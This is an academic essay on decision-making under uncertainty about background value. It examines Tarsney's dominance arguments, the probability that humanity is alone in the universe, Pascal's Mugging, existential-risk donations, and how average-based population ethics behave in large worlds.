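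Ranking infinite worlds by their average value per unit of volume would let us compare different backgrounds, but no finite civilization changes that average. We could use our own future to break ties between worlds with the same average. But if our uncertainty about the average were continuous, an exact tie with any given level would have probability zero, so the tie-breaker would have no effect and both options would be equally likely to reach that level.

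Tarsney assumes that the correct theory of value can usefully compare infinite worlds, and notes that there is no agreement yet on even the basic form of such a theory. Infinite worlds are at least as serious a problem for expected value as for dominance, so they give us no reason to prefer expected value. But an infinite background would restrain a cautious agent as a finite one does only if the theory could measure the difference between two infinite backgrounds in units as small as a single civilization's future.

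## The chance that we are alone

Suppose an agent doesn't know whether the universe is full of civilizations or contains only ours. Its spread for background value may be hundreds of times the stake, because a crowded universe could be wonderful or terrible. But that figure averages over both possibilities. Humanity's future adds very little to a highly uncertain total if the universe is crowded, but it is nearly all the value there will ever be if we are alone. In that case, the safe course guarantees half of the best possible outcome, and the agent is in the position of Methuselah without the box. How much this matters depends on how likely it is that we are alone.

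### How often the Drake equation gives an empty universe

The Drake equation estimates N, the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy. It multiplies the rate of star formation by the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per system, the fractions of those planets that develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and the number of years a civilization stays detectable. People usually enter one best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord show in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that doing so makes an empty galaxy look far less likely than it is.

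"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which the chance that a star has a civilization is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we set each factor to its average of 0.1, one star in a billion has a civilization. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10^44. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several low factors together can make civilizations extremely rare.

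For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues replaced each guess with a probability distribution. The distribution for how often life begins was by far the widest. They set its median at one origin of life per habitable planet, which is optimistic, but gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude because nobody knows how life starts. The average value of N was 27 million, yet the chance of being alone was 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. When they instead recombined other scientists' published guesses, those chances were 30% and 10%.

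They then took into account that we have seen no other civilizations. The 38% chance that we are alone barely changes if this means only that surveys of nearby stars have found no signals, but it rises to 85% if it means that nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy.

*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) gives a reason to prefer the smaller update. Across a wide range of assumptions, its model's median probability that we would have received a signal by now is below 42%, and below 6% if life usually takes as long to reach the space age as it did on Earth. If we had a 42% chance of noticing other civilizations, silence would multiply the odds that we are alone by about 1.7. At 6%, it would hardly change them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) treats the absence of old alien probes as stronger evidence than the lack of signals, because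 automation should let civilizations send probes with few resources. It concludes that the cleanest explanation is that no old civilization arose close enough to reach us, which leaves open what exists farther away.

### Is our own existence evidence?

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, argue that Sandberg and colleagues should have used the fact that at least one civilization exists. They exclude any rate so low that the observable universe would have had less than a 5% chance of producing even one civilization. The share of possibilities with fewer than one expected civilization then falls from 26% to 2.4% for the observable universe, and from 48% to 32% for the galaxy.

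Their starting figure of 26% is lower than the original 38%, apparently because they let the rate at which life begins vary by 50 powers of e rather than 50 powers of ten. A rough recalculation with these two spreads reproduces both figures. The cut-off also depends on the size of the universe. If the whole universe is thousands of times larger than the observable part, our existence requires only that civilizations be likely somewhere in the whole, so the rest of the observable universe could easily be empty. But background value covers the whole universe, and we can apply the same reasoning directly to the whole.

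We can weight each possible rate by its chance of producing at least one success, instead of using a sharp cut-off. *Beyond Mediocrity* (2023) does this for inhabited planets in the Milky Way. Let n be the expected number of civilizations in the whole universe. The chance of exactly one is ne^(−n), and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n). The probability that we are alone is the average of ne^(−n) divided by the average of 1 − e^(−n), with both averages taken over our uncertainty about n.

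If every tenfold range of n up to 10^20 is equally likely beforehand, the probability that we are alone is about 2%. If every value of n up to 10^20 is equally likely, the probability is one in 10^20. If every value of 1/n up to 10^20 is equally likely, which favours low rates, it is about 98%. *Beyond Mediocrity* calls these starting assumptions neutral, optimistic and pessimistic about life, respectively. Our existence has the same evidential weight in each case, but the probability depends almost entirely on the starting assumption.

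Some philosophers would give our existence far more weight as evidence. According to the self-indication assumption, we should favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers like us they imply. If the alternative to being alone is a universe with 1,000 civilizations like ours, this reduces a 38% chance of being alone to about 0.06%. But by the same reasoning, a philosopher could be almost certain that the universe is enormously populated without any astronomical evidence, and could favour ever larger populations without limit.

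Brewer, Lewis and Goodman reject this conclusion in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026). A crowded universe is more likely to contain somebody with exactly your memories. But if you think of yourself as drawn at random from all observers, you are less likely to be that particular observer the more observers there are, and in their method the two effects cancel.

Life's early start on Earth doesn't settle the matter either. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) found that the earliest microfossils make it at least 2.8 times more likely that life usually begins quickly than slowly. Even applying that whole factor to the 38% would lower it only to about 18%. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the early start does not rule out pessimistic possibilities.

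### If civilizations expand

The strongest case for a crowded universe starts from how early humanity appeared. Evolution may have to pass several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet's lifetime. The chance of completing n such steps within a time T grows as T^n, so planets that stay habitable for longer are much more likely to produce advanced life. Most stars last longer than the sun, some about 2,000 times longer. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should therefore appear after today, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

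"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" explains why we appeared so early by supposing that some civilizations expand at close to the speed of light and fill the space they reach, so a young civilization like ours can appear only before they arrive. The paper estimates that expanding civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume and that we would meet them in roughly 200 million to two billion years. It bases these estimates on when we appeared, the history of life on Earth and the fact that we see no such civilizations.

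On this model we are certainly not alone, and our stake is much smaller. Each civilization eventually controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, at most about 0.15% of the 20 billion in the accessible universe. If we died out, our neighbours would take most of our share.

However, the argument depends on our having appeared surprisingly early. Planets around small, long-lived stars may be unable to support advanced life, in which case we are not so early. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's. The argument also assumes that expanding civilizations exist, because it treats our date as typical of the dates at which they arise.

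Even if we are unsure about the model, it is another reason to think that more is at stake the fewer other civilizations there are. With no competitors, our descendants could have all 20 billion galaxies, more than 600 times as many as in a crowded universe.

### A larger universe is harder to leave empty

If each region the size of the accessible universe produces r civilizations on average, independently of the others, the probability that 153 other regions are all empty is e^(−153r). The table compares this with the probability for 68,000 regions, the number that recent measurements of curvature suggest.

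| Civilizations per region (r) | Chance that 153 other regions are empty | Chance that 68,000 are empty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 in 10 million | practically zero |
| 0.01 | 22% | practically zero |
| 0.001 | 86% | practically zero |
| 0.00001 | 99.8% | 51% |
| 0.0000001 | almost 100% | 99.3% |

The size of the universe has little effect on the chance that we are alone, because our uncertainty about r covers many more orders of magnitude than the difference between the two columns. If we knew that r was about 0.001, size would decide whether we were alone. I did a rough recalculation with Sandberg and colleagues' distributions, using a universe 3,400 times as large as the observable one and counting all the civilizations that had ever existed instead of only those detectable now. The chance of being alone fell only from 38% to about a third.

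The universe may be far larger still. Tarsney cites the physicist Brian Greene, who says that in many theories of the early universe, if the cosmos were shrunk to the size of Earth, our part of it would be far smaller than a grain of sand. That would make the whole at least about 10^30 times as large as our part. Even then, the same distributions give about a one in six chance that we are alone, before any correction for our own existence.

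### What a small chance of emptiness does to dominance

As an illustration, let q be the probability that the background is negligible. If it is not negligible, suppose it has a Laplace distribution with the same centre and a scale of 100 times the stake (a/ρ = 0.01). As before, the safe course is worth a/2, and the gamble is worth a with probability p and nothing otherwise.

One possible target for total value is just above what the empty universe would contain if humanity went extinct. If the universe is empty, the safe course is certain to reach this target, while the gamble misses it with probability 1 − p. The gamble therefore lowers the overall probability of reaching the target by q(1 − p).

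If the universe is not empty, the gamble helps when it succeeds and the background falls short of the target by between a/2 and a. It hurts when it fails and the background would have fallen short by less than a/2. The background lands in each of these ranges with a probability of about a/(4ρ), or 0.25%, so the gamble gains about (1 − q)(2p − 1) × a/(4ρ). It stops dominating once the loss exceeds the gain, which happens when

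q/(1 − q) > (2p − 1)/(1 − p) × a/(4ρ).

At p = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.02, so a 2% chance that the background is negligible is enough for a cautious civilization to refuse a gamble with a 90% chance of success.

| Chance of negligible background (q) | Spread (IQR) as a multiple of the stake | p above which the gamble dominates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 139 | 0.501 |
| 0.1% | 138 | 0.585 |
| 1% | 137 | 0.835 |
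| 2.4% | 134 | 0.916 |
| 10% | 118 | 0.979 |
| 38% | 43 | 0.996 |

The interquartile range is almost useless as a warning here. At q = 38%, it is still more than four times the tenfold benchmark, but dominance requires near certainty of success. The benchmark is misleading because it is based on a smooth distribution, and this one has a spike in the middle.

A wider background in the crowded worlds makes the problem worse. If ρ is 10,000 times the stake instead of 100, the gamble with a 90% chance of success stops dominating at q = 0.02%. The wider distribution puts less probability near any target, so the gamble gains less in those worlds, while its loss in the empty world stays the same.

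It helps to give some probability to worlds in between, where the background is a few times or a few hundred times the stake. Suppose the agent gives 2.1% to being alone, as in the neutral case above, and spreads the rest evenly over every tenfold range of ρ from a to 10^20 times a. The gamble then dominates when p is above about 0.87. This seems to describe our uncertainty more reasonably than a single Laplace distribution does, and under it a cautious civilization is free to refuse a 15% risk of extinction but not a 10% risk.

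### Where an extra unit of value counts most

Dominance establishes only what every agent must accept. An agent with a concave value function may be influenced even more easily by the possibility of empty worlds, because the function gives extra value the most weight where there is least value already.

With K equal to a, the function v/(v + K) made the agent almost risk-neutral when the background was known to be 1,000 times the stake. Now suppose the background is either that large or zero. Going from extinction to the best future raises the agent's score by 0.5 in the empty world, but by only about one millionth in the full world. The empty world therefore has more influence on the choice if its probability is above about two in a million. At a probability of 1%, it has about 5,000 times as much influence, and the agent takes the gamble only if p is above two thirds, as it would if it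 knew that nothing else existed.

This is a further difficulty for Forethought's argument that bounded views are linear in practice. The argument works for functions whose curvature fades as the total grows, but these functions also give very little weight to what happens in a full universe. The decision therefore depends mainly on the possibility that the universe is otherwise empty. A logarithmic agent is an extreme case. If it gives any probability to a world containing nothing but our future, it will refuse any chance of extinction.

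The result changes if the rest of the universe could be bad. A concave function gives the most weight to value in the worlds with the lowest totals, which may be full of suffering rather than empty. Suppose the agent counts every unit equally when the total is negative. It assigns a 10% probability to an empty universe and splits the rest evenly between enormous positive and enormous negative backgrounds. The negative worlds, where the agent is risk-neutral, have about nine times as much influence as the empty one, so the agent takes the gamble once p is above about 0.52. If its function flattens for very low totals as well as very high ones, the empty world again determines the choice, and the threshold returns to about two thirds.

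### Average utilitarianism and solipsism

Small worlds can dominate a decision even without risk aversion. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by the average lifetime welfare of everyone in them, so the fewer beings there are, the more one person can change the average. The population is smallest if solipsism is true, meaning that only I exist and other people are figments of my imagination. Tarsney (2021) considers it immodest to give this hypothesis a probability below one in a billion.

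*Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* describes an average utilitarian named Ava, who puts the chance that no one else exists at 10^−9 and otherwise believes there are 10^18 beings. Ava can take one unit of welfare or give 1,000 units to each of 1,000 others. If the others are real, the gift raises average welfare by 10^−12. If Ava is alone, taking the unit raises the average by one full unit, which is worth 10^−9 in expectation. The selfish option therefore has about 1,000 times the expected value, though Ava is almost certain that it does less good.

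Solipsism is only the most extreme case. Suppose an average utilitarian gives a 1% probability to a universe that will ever contain 10^20 beings and 99% to one that will contain 10^50. Improving one life raises the average 10^30 times more in the smaller universe. Even after allowing for its low probability, the smaller universe has about 10^28 times as much influence on the agent's choices. The agent with the function v/(v + K) has the same problem, because its actions also make the most difference when the universe contains little else of value. An empty universe is much more credible than solipsism, so it is harder to dismiss.

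### Should empty worlds decide?

One response is that the universe is too large for us to be alone, perhaps because the Big Bang we know of produced only a small part of what exists. Tarsney sets such multiverse hypotheses aside because the argument for ordinary choices doesn't need them, but notes that they add to our uncertainty about total value.

For existential choices, we need a lower probability of emptiness as well as more uncertainty. If a universe of modest size has a one in three chance of being otherwise empty, we would need to be about 94% confident in a vastly larger universe to bring q below 2%. The required q also shrinks as the background in the larger universe widens. If the larger universe is infinite, Tarsney's approach excludes it from the comparison, and dominance depends on how likely emptiness is if the universe is finite.

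Another response is that the background is never zero, because Earth has a past. The solipsism paper estimates that about 5 × 10^22 vertebrates have lived, 100 times the figure used earlier. With the same uncertainty about the value of their lives, the spread rises to 10^21 human lives, or 10,000 times the stake of an Earth-bound future. The gamble then dominates at barely better than even odds, even if we are alone. But the spread is 31 orders of magnitude smaller than a stake of 10^52 future lives, too small to have this effect. So being alone makes the choice large only if our descendants could leave Earth.

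Critics could instead object to letting small worlds have so much influence. Tarsney suggests that this might count against the average view itself, or show that it needs its own decision theory. One proposal, by Teruji Thomas, divides expected total welfare by expected population, which solves Ava's problem. But it can also prefer an option that is certain to turn out worse. Suppose a coin toss decides between two outcomes for each option:

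| | Heads | Tails | Expected total ÷ expected population |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 1 person at welfare 10 | 9 people at 20 | 19 |
| Second option | 9 people at 11 | 1 person at 21 | 12 |

The second option has the higher average however the coin lands, yet the rule chooses the first.

We could also ignore very unlikely worlds. That might deal with solipsism, but as Tarsney points out, small-population hypotheses are not always that improbable. Few of the estimates above make an empty universe unlikely enough to ignore. *Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* appeals to the self-indication assumption instead. If Ava discounts solipsism because it contains 10^18 times fewer observers, the generous option is much better. But the assumption also leads to the same confidence in enormous populations that Brewer and colleagues reject.

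*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, by Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, criticizes a view on which the value of adding a life can depend on facts about other lives that seem irrelevant. A similar objection seems to apply to an agent that uses a concave function of the world's total value, because its willingness to risk extinction depends on whether there are aliens it will never meet. The objection is serious if the function describes what lives are worth, but less serious if it only expresses caution about risk.

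That caution can be reasonable. Someone may care above all that the universe contains at least one flourishing civilization, and much less about whether it contains 1,000 or 1,001. If this person thinks there is even a 10% chance that we are alone, a gamble with a 90% chance of success adds a 1% chance that the universe will never have a lasting civilization.

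## Small changes in the probability of catastrophe

Hardly anyone will ever have to choose between half of humanity's future and a gamble on the whole of it. A donor or researcher can at most make a catastrophe slightly more or less likely, perhaps by one in a billion. A project that lowers the risk of extinction by that much still has humanity's whole future at stake, even though the tiny change in probability makes it look like a small gamble.

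For example, suppose the best future holds 10^52 lives and the background has a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10^45 lives. Consider two projects with the same expected value. The first is certain to improve the future by a billionth, which adds 10^43 lives. That is only 1% of the scale, so even the most cautious agent must value those lives almost in proportion to their number. The second has a one in a billion chance of saving a future that would otherwise be lost. Success would add 10^52 lives, which is ten million times the scale. A very cautious agent may count these lives as only about 100 times as good as the 10^43, even though there are a billion times as many. Making success less likely doesn't change this comparison, because an agent who maximizes expected weight just multiplies the weight of the future by a smaller probability.

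### A probability below which no prize is large enough

Tarsney considers a choice between a "sure thing" that saves *s* lives and a "long shot" that enables *a* lives with probability *p* and otherwise achieves nothing. Suppose *a* is astronomical and *p* × *a* is greater than *s*, so the long shot has the higher expected value.

Take a target for total value that the background misses by less than s. The sure thing will reach it, while the long shot will reach it only by succeeding. Choosing the long shot therefore costs the agent (1 − p) times the probability that the background lands in that range. In return, the long shot can't raise the chance of reaching any target by more than p, because it changes nothing unless it succeeds. It can therefore dominate only if

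p > (1 − p) × P,

where P is the highest probability that the background distribution gives to any range s lives wide. The size of the future, a, doesn't appear. If p is too low, no future is vast enough to make the long shot dominate.

This is a special case of Tarsney's Necessity Theorem, which covers any two options with finitely many outcomes. The first option can dominate only if its largest improvement is greater than the largest damage from its possible losses. The improvement is the increase in the probability of getting at least a given level of value, leaving the background aside. The damage is the reduction in the probability of reaching a given target, with the background included.

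P gets smaller as the spread grows. Half of the background probability lies within the interquartile range (IQR), so the most likely range with a width of s lives must have a probability of at least s/(2 × IQR). That probability isn't much higher for familiar distributions. It is about 0.69 × s/IQR for a Laplace distribution and 0.64 × s/IQR for a Cauchy distribution.

The exact threshold is about twice as high, because if the target is at the centre of the background distribution, the total would reach it half the time anyway, and the long shot's success helps only in the other half. If a is far larger than the spread, the long shot dominates once p is above about 1.39 × s/IQR for a Laplace background and 1.45 × s/IQR for a Cauchy. Tarsney uses s/IQR as a round figure. If the safe option saves ten lives for certain and the spread is a billion lives, the threshold is around one in 100 million.

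The room for caution grows if the operation discussed earlier could save many more people. That operation kills one person with probability 0.5 and saves two with probability p, and dominance needed a probability only 1% higher than expected value did. Tarsney keeps the same narrow Laplace background but lets the operation save 2,000 people instead of two. Its expected value is now positive if p is above 0.00025, but it dominates doing nothing only if p is above about 0.0030, twelve times as high. With a Cauchy background that has the same 95% interval, dominance requires p to be above about 0.0095.

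The theorem also gives an answer to Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle from Bostrom. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to reward you tomorrow. If you are sceptical, the stranger promises more. Someone who maximizes expected value can keep the wallet only if their credence in the promise falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, which Tarsney finds implausible. Someone who only has to respect dominance may keep the wallet once their credence falls below the threshold, however much the stranger promises.

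Tarsney's threshold differs from a rule that ignores every probability below some fixed level. Such a rule has to specify what counts as a single outcome, because we can divide any outcome into finer ones whose probabilities each fall below that level. Tarsney's threshold applies to the combined probability of all the good outcomes. It also rises with the value of the sure thing, so a probability too low to justify giving up 100 lives may be high enough to justify giving up one.

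### Two regimes

The threshold p* from earlier shows what happens between a small stake and an enormous one. If s is small compared with both a and ρ, the formula is approximately

p* = s / [ρ(1 − e^(−a/ρ))].

An agent who maximizes expected value needs p to be above s/a. For a cautious agent, ρ(1 − e^(−a/ρ)) replaces a in this formula. We can read this quantity as the least value that a cautious agent must assign to the future. It is close to a when a is small compared with ρ, and it never exceeds ρ. The table gives illustrative values.

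| a/ρ | Spread (IQR) as a multiple of a | Least credit for the future | Dominance threshold ÷ expected-value threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 139 | 0.995a | 1.005 |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | 0.95a | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.63a | 1.58 |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.10a | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000014 | 0.000001a | 1,000,000 |

When the future is small compared with the spread, doubling its size justifies almost twice the sacrifice. Once the future is much larger than the spread, further increases in its size don't change what dominance requires. Suppose ρ is 10^12 lives and the sure thing saves 100. The long shot then dominates if p is above 10^−10, whether the future holds the 10^17 lives of an Earth-bound civilization or Bostrom's 10^52. The dispute over which figure is right therefore doesn't affect what the most cautious agent must do, even though the expected values differ by 35 orders of magnitude.

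The long shot can therefore dominate even when the stake is large compared with ρ. In this example, a future of 10^52 lives is 10^40 times as large as ρ. A one in a billion chance of securing it still dominates saving 100 people, because the future counts for at least 10^12 lives, and a billionth of that is 1,000. An agent with the same background who faced the civilization's choice could refuse almost any risk of extinction, because the safe course there secures half of the future. A very cautious agent values half of 10^52 lives nearly as much as the whole, and a hundred lives at almost nothing by comparison.

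The ratio s/p, the number of lives given up per unit of probability gained, has to be small compared with the spread. Tarsney gives the example of a choice between saving 100 lives and lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by 10^−9. Here s/p is 10^11, so the spread must be well above 10^11 lives. Tarsney finds it quite plausible, "though perhaps not indisputable", that our uncertainty about the whole universe is at least that great. If the same sacrifice lowered the risk by only 10^−30, the expected gain would still be 10^22 lives, but the spread would have to exceed about 10^32. Tarsney thinks it more plausible that we may save the 100 in that case.

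Caution is still available when many donors act together, because the answer doesn't change as long as their total sacrifice remains small compared with the spread. If 1,000 donors face the first choice together, they give up 100,000 lives for a reduction of one in a million, and s/p is still 10^11.

Tarsney expects readers to worry that the dominance principle demands too much here, since a one in a billion chance already feels like a gamble a sensible person may decline. He replies that the principle has far better support than our intuitions about such gambles, so if a long shot turns out to dominate the sure thing, we should revise our view of the long shot. I find this convincing for anyone who accepts the background distribution, but someone shocked by the result has a reason to re-examine how they arrived at that distribution's spread.

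### Moving a probability that is already intermediate

In the long shot described so far, humanity was certain to lose its future if the agent chose the sure thing. Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that real choices are almost never like this. A candidate you might vote for has a substantial chance of winning whether or not you vote, and your vote raises that chance very slightly. Humanity likewise has a substantial chance of surviving the coming dangers. A donation could raise that chance by a tiny amount, but neither survival nor catastrophe is improbable.

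People tend to describe such a donation as having a tiny chance of making an enormous difference. Tarsney argues that we should care about how well things turn out, not how much of it was our doing. Dominance also considers only how well things turn out. If history is so chaotic that any donation has a large chance of causing a catastrophe and a very slightly larger chance of preventing one, dominance treats it exactly like a donation that can only help, with a probability equal to that small difference.

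In an example from Tarsney, with our own numbers, an agent has roughly an even chance of gaining a million units of value. The agent can either add one unit for certain or raise the chance of the million by two in a million, which has twice the expected value. If the background value follows a Laplace distribution, the second option dominates once the distribution's scale is above about 261,000 units. That threshold would be about 627,000 if the agent otherwise had no chance of gaining the million.

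To see why the requirement falls, let q be the probability that humanity survives without the donation, and suppose its future would then be worth far more than ρ. A pessimist cares about reaching some low target, which would easily be met if humanity survived, so saving s lives helps only if humanity dies out, with probability 1 − q. For an agent who cares about very high targets, saving s lives helps only if humanity survives, with probability q. The donation dominates only if p is high enough for both agents, so the threshold is s/ρ multiplied by the larger of q and 1 − q. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving anyway, the threshold is 20% lower than s/ρ. At even odds, it reaches its minimum of half of s/ρ.

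That calculation assumes that a surviving civilization is worth exactly a, but we are very unsure how good its future would be. If the possible values are spread over a range far wider than ρ (say, exponentially), the total is unlikely to land within s lives of a high target, so the sure thing loses most of its advantage in worlds where civilization survives. Its remaining advantage is mainly in the extinction worlds, and with a 20% risk of extinction the threshold is about a fifth of s/ρ. Uncertainty about the future's value therefore makes dominance easier to achieve, but usually by less than a factor of ten, whereas estimates of p differ by many orders of magnitude.

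Other ways of resisting tiny probabilities do worse under the realistic description. On some theories, agents should ignore the most extreme outcomes at each end of a distribution, up to a total probability of, say, one in a million. Such agents would ignore a one in a billion chance of saving a future that would otherwise be lost. But they would still count the benefit of a donation that adds one in a billion to an 80% chance of survival, because survival is far too probable to ignore. Tarsney shows that agents who follow this approach, or who maximize the expectation of a bounded utility function, can be as willing as expected value maximizers to give up a sure good for tiny shifts in intermediate probabilities.

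Any theory that always forbids such sacrifices must break at least one of three rules: that preferences never run in a circle, that a weak dominance principle holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse. Tarsney concludes that people who dislike these sacrifices should say only that we may refuse them. The Necessity Theorem fits this conclusion because, below its threshold, an agent may choose either option.

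### Is reducing existential risk required?

Whether a donor must favour reducing existential risk depends on how much a given amount of money lowers that risk. The two $1 million grants compared earlier come from *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. In it, Tarsney assumes that the public health grant produces 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, or years of life in good health, and that the other grant makes humanity slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years.

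Tarsney's estimate of that effect is deliberately low. It assumes that if humanity devoted all its labour to survival for a thousand years, about 10^16 working hours, the chance of survival would rise by only one percentage point. A million-dollar grant pays ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours. If every hour contributes equally, the grant lowers the risk by 2 × 10^−14. Tarsney thinks the estimate could justifiably be several orders of magnitude higher, since early work on a neglected problem usually achieves more than the average hour would.

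Tarsney also derives higher figures from other people's estimates. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie put the risk of extinction from misused biotechnology this century at between 1.6 in a million and 2%, and thought spending $250 billion could reduce that risk by at least 1% in relative terms. Benjamin Todd estimated that spending $100 billion could lower total extinction risk by one percentage point.

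The table shows how wide a Laplace background each estimate requires. This illustrative calculation counts 50 healthy years as one life saved, so the public health grant saves 200 lives. It uses the simple case in which the future would otherwise be lost.

| Source of the estimate | Reduction in risk from $1 million | Spread (IQR) needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's lower bound | 2 × 10^−14 | 1.4 × 10^16 lives |
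| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, low risk | 6.4 × 10^−14 | 4 × 10^15 lives |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, high risk | 8 × 10^−10 | 3 × 10^11 lives |
| Todd | 10^−7 | 3 × 10^9 lives |

Tarsney's safe minimum for the spread, a billion lives, is too narrow for any row of the table, but the true spread is probably much wider. On the assumptions used earlier, uncertainty about whether past vertebrates had good lives gives a spread of about 10^19 human lives, which is wide enough for every row even if nothing lives beyond Earth. A spread of about 10^13, the human equivalent of all past mammals weighted by lifespan and neurons, would be wide enough for only the last two rows.

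The relevant probability may also be lower than the table suggests, because most of the grant's expected value may depend on civilization then spreading to the stars, lasting for a very long time and supporting enormous numbers of minds. Tarsney thinks the probability that the grant makes a difference and all of this happens could be 10^−18 or less. Someone more optimistic could reasonably put it at 10^−8 or more. By the same calculation, dominance needs a spread of about 3 × 10^20 lives if the probability is 10^−18, and about 3 × 10^10 if it is 10^−8.

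A cautious agent doesn't need all of those assumptions, because it values the future at no more than about ρ. If ρ is just over 10^16, the scale that Tarsney's lower bound requires, then 10^17 lives on Earth are enough to reach almost all of that value. The donor needs humanity to last about a billion years at its present size, but not to build anything around other stars. If lasting that long is very unlikely, the required spread grows beyond what an Earth-bound future could match, and the case again depends on space settlement.

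Tarsney concludes that our background uncertainty is probably wide enough that even people who distrust tiny probabilities must favour reducing existential risk whenever doing so maximizes expected value. But Tarsney calls this conclusion "not particularly robust". Other reasonable estimates would make the choice optional, so Tarsney considers such cases borderline.

The possibility of a nearly empty universe is one reason to agree that they are. When an agent is unsure which of several Laplace backgrounds with the same centre is right, the probability threshold for a long shot with an enormous prize is s, the value given up, times the average of 1/ρ, where ρ is the background's width. Narrow backgrounds therefore affect the threshold most. Suppose there is a 1% chance that we are alone and that animals' lives have neither positive nor negative value. The background would then consist of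 little more than the roughly 10^11 people who have ever lived. If we are unsure how good their lives were by about a tenth of a good life each, ρ is about 10^10. The threshold for giving up 200 lives is then at least 2 × 10^−10, however wide the background is in the other 99% of cases. Todd's estimate is well above that and the higher biotechnology estimate is four times as high, but Tarsney's lower bound is too low by a factor of 10,000.

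## How large a background average-based views of population need

The agents considered so far add up value across the whole world. Other people care about average welfare, or think that extra people matter less when there are already many. A large background can make a choice small on these views too, but for a different reason. The more unaffected beings there are, the less any choice can change the average, even if we know exactly how many there are and how well they live.

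### Three kinds of view

In average utilitarianism, only average lifetime welfare matters. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount c, the critical level, from each person's lifetime welfare and adds up the results, so an extra person improves the world only if their welfare is above c. Total utilitarianism is the special case in which c is zero.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced variable value views, which fall between the total and average views. The simplest kind multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that rises more and more slowly towards a limit. Extra people therefore count almost fully in a small population but hardly at all in a very large one.

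Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create many new people at 1.5. A total utilitarian prefers to create the new people if there are enough of them. An average utilitarian prefers to help the existing people however many new ones we could create, because helping them raises the average to 2, while adding people at 1.5 can't raise it above 1.5.

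### When averaging gives the same ranking as adding

Tarsney and Thomas show that this disagreement disappears once there are enough other beings. Suppose the background contains |Z| beings with an average welfare of c, and an option adds a population X of size |X|. Let V(X) be the sum of the amounts by which the welfare of the people in X exceeds c. Adding someone at exactly c leaves the average where it was, and any excess is spread over the whole population. The new average is therefore

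c + V(X)/(|X| + |Z|).

Suppose either population X or population Y could be added to a background population Z. An average utilitarian prefers X if V(X)/(|X| + |Z|) is greater than V(Y)/(|Y| + |Z|), where |X| is the number of people in X and V(X) is the sum of each of those people's welfare minus the background's average welfare. When the background is enormous, the two denominators are almost equal, so the average utilitarian prefers the option with the higher V. A critical-level utilitarian who uses the background's average as the critical level prefers the same option, because V is the total that they maximize.

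Multiplying out the inequality shows how large the background must be. If V(X) is greater than V(Y), the average view also ranks X higher once

|Z| > [|X|V(Y) − |Y|V(X)] / [V(X) − V(Y)].

This is Theorem 1 of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. The threshold depends on the two options, so no single background is large enough for every choice.

Suppose ten billion people can either live at welfare 2 and then go extinct, or live at welfare 1 and be followed by 10^17 more people at welfare 1. Assume the background population's average welfare is zero.

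| Background population | Average welfare with extinction | Average welfare with survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 10^9 | 1.82 | almost 1 |
| 10^10 | 1 | almost 1 |
| 10^11 | 0.18 | almost 1 |
| 10^13 | 0.002 | 0.9999 |

Under the formula, the threshold is about 1.0000002 × 10^10, just above the size of the present generation and ten million times smaller than the future population at stake. Ten billion beings at welfare zero would halve the average of a small population at welfare 2, but they would barely affect the average of 10^17 people.

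Making the future larger doesn't raise the threshold. If the future is far larger than both the present generation and the background, its own average f becomes the average of the whole world. If the present generation would have a welfare of w in the world where it goes extinct, the background must then be larger than the present generation by a factor of about

(w − f)/(f − c).

In Tarsney and Thomas's example, the choice is between raising ten billion people from welfare 1 to 2 and adding 10^32 people at 1.5. By the formula above, a background population of 10^13 people switches the average utilitarian's preference from the first option to the second if the background's average welfare is below about 1.4995.

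### The background sets the standard

In the examples above, survival ranks higher because future people are better off than the background population. If average welfare were 1.5 in the background population and 1 among future people, a larger background would only strengthen the average utilitarian's case for extinction.

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) notes that wild animals make up most of Earth's past population and may well have had lives that were bad on balance. If the background's average is negative, an average utilitarian could welcome human survival even if most future lives were not worth living, as long as they were less bad than the background. Many philosophers find this kind of implication extremely implausible. But when Mogensen and colleagues asked members of the public to compare concrete populations, people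 tended to approve of adding miserable lives that raised the average, though they tended to disapprove of the same idea in the abstract.

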